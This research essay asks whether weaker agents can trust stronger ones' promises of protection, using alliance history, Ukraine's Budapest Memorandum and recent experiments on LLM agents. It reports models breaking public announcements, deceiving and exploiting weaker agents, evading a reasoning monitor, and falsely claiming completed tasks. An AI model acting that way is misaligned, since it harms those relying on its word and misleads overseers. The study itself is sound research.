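In an influential 1991 article, the political scientist James Morrow argued that when allies are of unequal strength, the stronger one provides security in exchange for some of the weaker one's autonomy. The weaker ally might provide military bases, for instance, or let the stronger one influence its policies. The newcomer on the computing cluster asks for a similar concession when it requests an account with wide permissions.

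Morrow expected unequal alliances to last longer than equal ones, and in data on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965, they did. One of his reasons, which Miyaoka quotes in *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model*, is that the weaker side's contribution does not depend on its strength. A harbour, for example, is equally useful to a naval power whether its host has a small army or a large one. But when two equal allies pool their armies, a change in either one's strength means they have to renegotiate.

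Morrow also predicted that an ally whose military power grows will demand more autonomy from its partner, and that a partner will demand more from an ally in decline. This resembles a newcomer reopening the terms as it grows stronger, but the prediction doesn't always hold. Miyaoka notes that Japan's military spending rose for most of the period after 1960 and that Japan took on a larger role in its alliance with the United States. Yet the area of the American bases in Japan barely changed between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s. One explanation is that the bases also protect Japan, in the way Schelling said troops protect an ally when they could not escape an attack.

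In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds found that states kept their promises to allies about 75 percent of the time. Changes in a state's military strength since signing, in either direction, were among the strongest predictors of a broken promise. Major powers also broke their promises more often than minor ones, perhaps because they need allies less. A weak state may therefore be allied for decades in peacetime with a partner that is more likely than most to fail it in war.

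In 1984, the political scientist Glenn Snyder wrote that every ally faces the dangers of abandonment, when a partner fails to help, and entrapment, when a partner drags it into a war over interests it does not share. Reducing one danger tends to increase the other, because a state that proves its loyalty to avoid abandonment finds it harder to stay out of its partner's quarrels. The Stimson Center's *Fit for Purpose?*, which surveyed foreign policy elites in 26 countries allied or closely linked to the United States, found that they feared entrapment as much as abandonment.

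The running example has so far left out the harm from entrapment. The newcomer may have enemies who start attacking the cluster once it moves in. If they raise the average loss to raids from 4 to 6 and the newcomer then stops defending, the older agent keeps only 2.5 per period after paying the fee, compared with the 6 it had alone.

### When one side must disarm first

Alliance data mostly concern attacks by outsiders. Civil wars provide better evidence about whether the stronger side will restrain itself, because a settlement usually requires rebels to disarm and give up territory to a government that could then destroy them. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), the political scientist Barbara Walter found that negotiations ended 55 percent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990, but only 20 percent of civil wars. Civil war talks always succeeded when an outside power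 agreed to enforce the terms. Otherwise they usually failed, whatever the two sides' aims, ideology or ethnicity.

Civil war negotiations often failed after the parties had reached a compromise. Walter's later book, *Committing to Peace* (2002), reports that 62 percent of negotiations between 1940 and 1992 led to a signed agreement, but the parties never carried out almost half of those agreements. Walter attributes this to their fear of what would happen to them once they had disarmed.

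An outside guarantor can calm this fear only if it has its own interest in keeping the peace, enough force to punish either side, and a way to show that it will use that force. In Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, more than a thousand Commonwealth troops were present in 1980 while guerrillas gathered at agreed camps, and the settlement survived the election that followed. Rwanda's 1993 settlement had a much weaker guarantor. After Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers in April 1994, Belgium withdrew its contingent. The Security Council then voted to cut the UN force to 270 people during the genocide of the Tutsi.

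Outside powers may prefer to guarantee settlements that already look likely to hold, which could explain part of their success. Even so, Walter's results support putting an enforcer in place before the weaker side gives up its means of resistance.

### Ukraine since 1994

Ukraine gave up nuclear weapons, a possible source of leverage, in return for written promises. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained on Ukrainian territory, though Moscow controlled the launch codes. On 5 December 1994, Ukraine joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons and signed the Budapest Memorandum with Russia, the United States and Britain. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996.

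In the memorandum, the three powers promised Ukraine restraint but hardly any defence. They agreed to respect its "independence and sovereignty and the existing borders", and not to use force against it or coerce it economically. If an aggressor used or threatened to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, they would ask the UN Security Council to help. If anyone questioned whether they were keeping their commitments, they would consult one another. American negotiators insisted on calling these commitments "assurances", because they used "guarantees" for alliances with a military obligation. Ukrainian and Russian use the same word for both.

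In 2014 Russia broke the promise of restraint by seizing and annexing Crimea and then sending forces into eastern Ukraine. Ukraine called for the consultations that the memorandum provided for, but Russia refused to take part. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions, but the United States at first declined to send weapons. After Russia launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022, both countries supplied large amounts of weapons, intelligence and money. Neither sent troops to fight, which they had never promised to do. If they had signed a defence pact, it would count as broken under the rule that Berkemeier and Fuhrmann use, even though the aid helped Ukraine to survive as an independent state.

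It is uncertain whether keeping the warheads would have protected Ukraine. Ukraine would have had to gain control of them, pay for their upkeep and endure hostility from both Russia and the West. But once it had given them up, it could not get them back if Russia ever broke its promise.

Ukraine has since sought a promise of defence. In September 2025, 26 countries led by France and Britain offered to contribute to a force that would support it after a ceasefire, and in January 2026 France and Britain signed a declaration of intent to send troops. 24 Kanal's *US promised Ukraine security guarantees at the level of NATO's Article 5* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Ukraine and the United States put joint proposals in a document they planned to send to Moscow. Article 5 treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, but each member then takes "such action as it deems necessary", so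 each can decide whether to fight.

The American offer to Ukraine has several conditions. Jared Kushner, President Trump's son-in-law and envoy, said that any guarantee would go to Congress and must be unlikely ever to be used, according to Zoria's *Washington now says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, identified further conditions, according to h.ua's *US proposed a complicated process for approving security guarantees for Ukraine* (2026). Russia would have to approve the guarantee, Trump would have to find that it served American interests, and the parties would have to agree on a post-war security order for Europe. If approval by Congress, Russia and Trump and agreement on the European order each had an independent 70 percent chance, the chance of getting all four would be 24 percent.

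Kushner said on 19 November that Moscow had agreed to guarantees modelled on Article 5. The institute's analysts answered that the Kremlin had consistently rejected almost any guarantee that would work, including foreign troops in Ukraine. Giving Russia a veto would let the country Ukraine needs protection from decide what protection it gets. The requirement that the guarantee be unlikely to come into use also makes the protector's reliability hard to judge, because a protector that promises help only where it expects never to provide it can go years without breaking a promise or showing what it would do in a war.

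As of early December 2026, Ukraine has no binding American guarantee. President Zelensky said on 21 November that he saw no concrete steps in the documents. NATO's secretary general has since said that the United States will take part in guarantees after a lasting truce or a peace deal, but UNN's *Security guarantees for Ukraine* (2026) notes that he did not specify what the United States would have to do. Russia demands that Ukraine withdraw from the whole Donbas region before a ceasefire, which Ukraine has refused to do. If it accepted, Ukraine would again have to carry out its side of a deal first, by giving up fortified territory before any guarantee took effect.

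### Applying the rates to the running example

If a weaker agent trusts the entrant to restrain itself and doubts only whether it will defend the agent, the chance of defence needs to be at least 0.375 for the agent to accept. The rate at which states honoured promises to defend others before 1945 was easily high enough, and the average rate for 1816 to 2003 is just high enough. The rate since 1945 is 14 percent, which is far too low.

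But these rates cover only attacks that took place, and a promise can also prevent attacks. If the entrant's promise deterred half the raids, the weaker agent would keep about 6.8 even if the entrant stopped only 14 percent of the rest. That deterrent might not last long on a cluster. A state can go decades without anyone testing its protector, but raiders may probe a computer network every hour and soon discover that the entrant seldom responds.

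None of these rates can be used as p, the chance that the whole guarantee holds, because p also depends on restraint. The early rate of 61 percent is close to the threshold of 0.62 only by coincidence.

The rates would be a poor guide to AI agents even for defence alone. A government deciding whether to honour an alliance weighs its soldiers' lives and its voters' reaction, while the newcomer on the cluster uses some machine time and can be replaced overnight by its operator. The 102 tests of defence pacts also involved many different governments, whereas a thousand clusters might all rely on copies of one model. If those copies shared a flaw, all thousand promises could fail on the same day, so a thousand kept promises would be much weaker evidence than they appeared. The older agent would learn more from the newcomer's own record of stopping raids, which could gain more cases in a week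 than the record of alliances has in two centuries.

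## Do present AI agents keep promises to one another, and to weaker ones?

No AI agent has a long record as a protector, but researchers have begun to measure how often agents do what they tell one another they will do. Agents often do something else when they gain from it and nothing stops them. Most of the evidence comes from simple games with known payoffs, and all the models tested are older than the best available in December 2026.

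### What agents announce and what they do

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models in six games, each played once in groups of three to five. In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, friends split a restaurant bill equally, and each orders a cheap dish or an expensive one. They are all better off if everyone orders the cheap dish than if everyone orders the expensive one, but each gains by ordering the expensive one whatever the others do. The model saw what it and the other players had publicly announced they would do. It then chose in private, with no penalty for acting differently from what it had announced.

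The models departed from their announcements in 56.6 percent of scenarios. Most did so between 54 and 68 percent of the time, but Alibaba's small Qwen3-30B did so only 29.4 percent of the time. Models took the opportunity to gain 72.9 percent of the time when it wouldn't harm the group, and 38.4 percent of the time when the group would lose. The 38.4 percent figure matters more to a weaker agent, because a newcomer that seizes everything gains at the weaker agent's expense.

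The researchers assigned the promises that these models broke, rather than letting the models make their own, so that every model would have the same opportunities to gain by lying. They also told each model to maximise its own outcome. The 56.6 percent therefore shows how often models followed that instruction when it conflicted with a promise attributed to them. Shi and colleagues expect that models would also break promises they made themselves.

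Another model, GPT-5.1, rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements. Most of it either did not mention the announcement or did not acknowledge departing from it. A monitor that looks for deceptive reasoning would miss such cases. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so the promise's absence from that reasoning is weak evidence of how a model reached its decision.

Many of the same researchers then let agents make their own announcements in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick played the six games in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others.

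Every model's honesty varied from game to game. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in a game where the reward depends on the lowest effort any player makes, but broke 61.9 percent of them in a game where someone has to volunteer to make a sacrifice. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15.3 to 96.7 percent, and Llama's from 10.2 to 98.6 percent. A weaker agent may therefore learn little from an entrant's good record in one kind of work about how that entrant will behave in another.

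Where agents broke their word most often, more than 90 percent of the breaches already appeared in their private plans. This may differ from the low awareness in the one-shot games because here each agent was asked to plan both what it would do and what it would say.

Agents can break their announcements in ways that benefit one another. When five Llama agents played the Diner's Dilemma together, they broke 98.4 percent of their announcements by saying they would order the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. Each earned 2.99 per round, almost the 3 they would have earned if everyone had always cooperated. Agents can also be honest without cooperating. When one Claude agent joined four GPT agents, they all began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish, and their trust in one another had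 risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but they still earned only 2 each. Similarly, a newcomer that truthfully announces it will stop defending the weaker agent is honest, but it is no longer useful to that agent.

### Promises that agents have no means to keep

Some promises fail because the agent cannot carry them out. *Empty Commitments* measured how often this happens when users ask a model to do something later, such as remind them the next morning. Four small models with no tools for acting later failed in 45.9 percent of responses, either by promising something they couldn't do or by claiming they had already done it. The rate is at least 31.5 percent even if every disputed case is counted in the models' favour. OpenAI's much more capable GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4 percent, although it judged its own replies. It usually explained that it couldn't do what the user asked.

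The researchers tried three remedies on the small models. Telling the models what they could and could not do between messages reduced failures to 25.0 percent when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Strictly instructing them never to promise anything they had not scheduled worked better, but when they had the scheduler, it also made them refuse 8.8 percentage points more of the requests they could have fulfilled. Checking each reply and having the model rewrite the bad ones removed nearly all the failures when there were no tools, and raised needless refusals by only 0.8 points when there was a scheduler.

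These promises were made to people, but an agent that promises another agent protection can make the same mistake. The mistake was much more common in small models, so the weaker agent may be more likely to make it than the entrant, for instance by promising a fee it has no authority to pay.

### When one agent is stronger

*When Agents Lie* also had one Llama agent play the Diner's Dilemma with four stronger agents. With GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agent earned 0.82 per round while the others earned 2.37. With Claude Opus 4.6 agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. It tended to order the cheap dish when the others said they would, but they then ordered the expensive one. Always ordering the expensive dish would have guaranteed it at least 2 per round.

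The Llama agent saw everyone's choices and payoffs after each round, but the gap lasted for all ten rounds. Letting it announce last made things worse, because it then had more false announcements to act on. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how agents interpret announcements rather than to ability. The gaps were much smaller in the other games. In the Diner's Dilemma, however, Llama's willingness to cooperate helped it when it played with other Llama agents but hurt it badly when it played with other models.

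Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) studied unequal bargaining over real belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and AI agents made all the deals without consulting them. In two of the four versions of the market that the company ran, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

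For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer, in a market where the average price was about $20. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus as the seller and $38 with Haiku. But people rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results. Participants exchanged goods only in a version where everyone had Opus, so nobody lost money to a stronger agent, though they did not know which version was real when they answered.

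Other studies found smaller or less consistent gaps. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 percent more than buyers in deals between two strong agents. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between supply-chain buyers and sellers, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9 percent of the gains, and the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2 percent. Across companies, the more capable model did not always do better. Alibaba's best model kept 27 percent of the gains when it sold to other companies' best models, while Google's kept 48 percent.

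A weaker agent can usually afford to overpay a little for protection. In the running example, overpaying by 13 percent, roughly what Haiku's users lost on the average item, would raise the fee from 1.5 to about 1.7. The agent would still be much better off than without protection, and 1.7 is the fee that gives the growing entrant enough reason to keep its promise. Accepting a deal that is worse than no deal is more dangerous. In Liang and Xu's study, the least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for mid-range models and none for the best. A simple profit calculation before signing would have caught these contracts. In the running example, it would reject any fee above 4.

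Agents with more power than others can also abuse it. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) simulated groups of language models that shared resources but had unequal power. In its case studies, some agents exploited their power and some manipulated others with false information.

A stronger agent may also fail to help even when it would lose nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told agents to help one another in a setting designed so that helpers gave up nothing. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17 percent of the best possible group result, while the smaller o3-mini achieved 50 percent. A weaker agent therefore cannot assume that a more capable entrant will defend it better, even if the entrant has no reason to break its promise.

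### What makes agents keep their word

Researchers first studied broken agreements between AI agents using programs built for particular games, such as Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and then write their moves in secret. In 2022, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues found that Diplomacy agents able to agree on joint plans beat agents that could not, but were vulnerable to agents that broke their agreements. Punishing those agents removed most of the advantage of cheating. In the same year, Meta's Cicero reached human-level play by combining a language model with strategic planning. Later work has used general-purpose language models, which can play many games without being rebuilt for each one, so researchers can compare several remedies for broken agreements on the same agents.

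Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had agents negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several weeks of payments and production. Nothing enforced the contract. Agents broke it in 16 to 90 percent of episodes when their partner kept to it, and they continued to do so when the contracts were easy to fulfil. Telling agents not to break the contract, or adding institutional incentives, reduced breaches to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent. The agents also earned significantly less.

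Even the highest of those reduced rates would be low enough for the weaker agent in the running example, which needs only a 62 percent chance that the guarantee will hold. But the entrant's instructions are written by its operator, and the weaker agent may be unable to read them. Outside incentives are therefore more useful to the weaker agent than instructions it cannot check.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four such arrangements. Six language models played four games in which each player can gain by exploiting the others. Without any arrangement, the recent models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned at length first. The researchers then tried the following:

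- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with an 80 percent chance of another round after each one.
- **Reputation:** players meet new partners each round and see what those partners did recently. A fuller version also shows how the partners' own past partners had behaved.
- **Mediation:** players can let a third party choose for them, under a plan that everyone can see.
- **Contracts:** players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

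For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a version and the players voted on which to use. In the scores below, 0 is what a player gets if everyone defects and 1 is what it gets if everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average of all six models | Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | GPT-4o, the weakest performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.13 | −0.13 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
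| Reputation | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.14 | 0.45 |

Contracts worked best on average but produced the widest gap between these two models. Gemini scored above 1, meaning it got more than it would have if everyone had cooperated, and some of that came from the other players. GPT-4o gained from every arrangement, but did about as well under simple repetition as under contracts. Some of its losses came from its own mistakes in mediated games, where it sometimes concluded that letting the mediator choose was best, then chose at random to stay unpredictable.

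The researchers also simulated what would happen if successful models spread. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, average scores rose to at least 0.99, but this was partly because the less successful models became rarer, not because the weakest models did well. Against the final population, GPT-4o would have scored only 0.25 with mediation and 0.37 with contracts.

All four arrangements can in theory sustain full cooperation, so their different results reflect how well the models used them. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts did well because they state the new incentives explicitly, while a reputation has to be interpreted. These results are for particular versions of each arrangement, and an improved reputation system might do much better.

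One of the four games resembles a protection bargain, because one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In this game, most models proposed contracts that would have made cooperation stable only 50 to 67 percent of the time, compared with at least 81 percent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better, at 83 percent. A weaker agent might therefore be better off starting from a tested contract than writing its own.

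*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested promises that fall due later. Two agents crossed a board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the right colour for each move. On some boards, one agent could reach its goal alone while the other needed help. Agents could promise to supply chips for each other's future moves, then refuse when the time came. The agents did poorly on these unequal boards, but enforced contracts could produce better results than ordinary trading. In one version, the weaker agent could pledge up to 20 points from its eventual winnings. A chip was worth only 5 points to the stronger agent, so both could gain if the stronger agent helped.

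Enforcement in these games is automatic and cannot fail, but real enforcement systems can fail. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* suggests that before signing, the parties should write down each assumption their guarantee depends on, who is responsible for it and what happens if it turns out to be false. Such contracts could let small organisations deal with providers whose systems they cannot inspect, as long as writing the contracts and finding the proofs does not take too many resources.

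### An experiment on the full bargain

None of these experiments tests whether a stronger agent, admitted now in return for defence later, keeps its promise as the gap in power widens. Wyse and colleagues come closest by testing delayed promises between unequal players, but they used the same model on both sides and kept the inequality fixed. Tewolde describes ongoing work on whether cooperation can survive stronger agents without exposing weaker ones to exploitation.

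An experiment on the full bargain could use the payoffs of the running example. Two language models would play the weaker agent and the entrant, and software would play the raider. The entrant would first write its own promise, and the weaker agent would decide once whether to admit the entrant. Each period after that, the weaker agent would choose whether to pay the fee, and the entrant would choose whether to defend, do nothing or attack. Raids would come at random in half of the periods and cause a loss of 8 if nobody stopped them, so the entrant could sometimes neglect its duty without consequence.

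| What happens in a period | Weaker agent's average payoff | Entrant's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The weaker agent has refused admission | 6 | 0 |
| It pays and the entrant defends | 8.5 | 1 |
| It pays and the entrant does nothing | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| It withholds the fee and the entrant does nothing | 6 | 0 |
| The entrant attacks in period t | 2, then and in every later period | 8 − 3(1/2)^t, then nothing |

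The last row uses the growing entrant from the earlier example, for which the cost of resistance halves each period. In a comparison group, that cost would stay at 3. The game would have a 15 percent chance of ending after each period, which has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.85. A fixed number of periods would be worse, because the entrant would have an extra reason to attack in the last one.

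In theory, a purely self-interested entrant attacks only if it grows, and then in period 4. The results would therefore help show whether an entrant keeps its word only while doing so is in its interest, or even when it is not.

The experiment would also have to separate power from ability. The researchers could first give both roles to the same model, then pair a strong model as entrant with a weak one as incumbent, and then swap the two. They should tell only some of the entrants to maximise their payoff, since that instruction may explain much of the promise-breaking in the one-shot games. Other groups could test a fee of 1.7 or a bond worth 1.33 to the entrant, either of which is enough in theory to prevent an attack.

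Another group could use a rule from *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) that lets agents choose which facts about themselves to disclose but not falsify them. The weaker agent could then ask for proof of how strong the newcomer had become, and treat a refusal as a warning.

The main measures would be how often the weaker agent accepts, how many raids the entrant stops, when the entrant attacks, and whether the weaker agent ends up with more than the 6 per period it would have had alone. As in *When Agents Lie*, the entrant would write private plans, which would show whether it intended to attack when it made its promise. In each period, the weaker agent would also state how likely it thought the entrant was to keep its word. Comparing those estimates with what happened would show whether the weaker agent noticed the danger before it lost anything.

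If the entrants that break their word attack in period 4, accepting is worthwhile only if at least 26 percent of entrants keep their promise for good. Measuring a rate near that level to within 7 percentage points would take about 150 games that last until period 4. Only 52 percent of games would last that long, so each group would need about 290 games. A later version could replace the points with machine time on a working cluster, because agents might be more or less likely to betray a partner when real jobs and gains are at stake.
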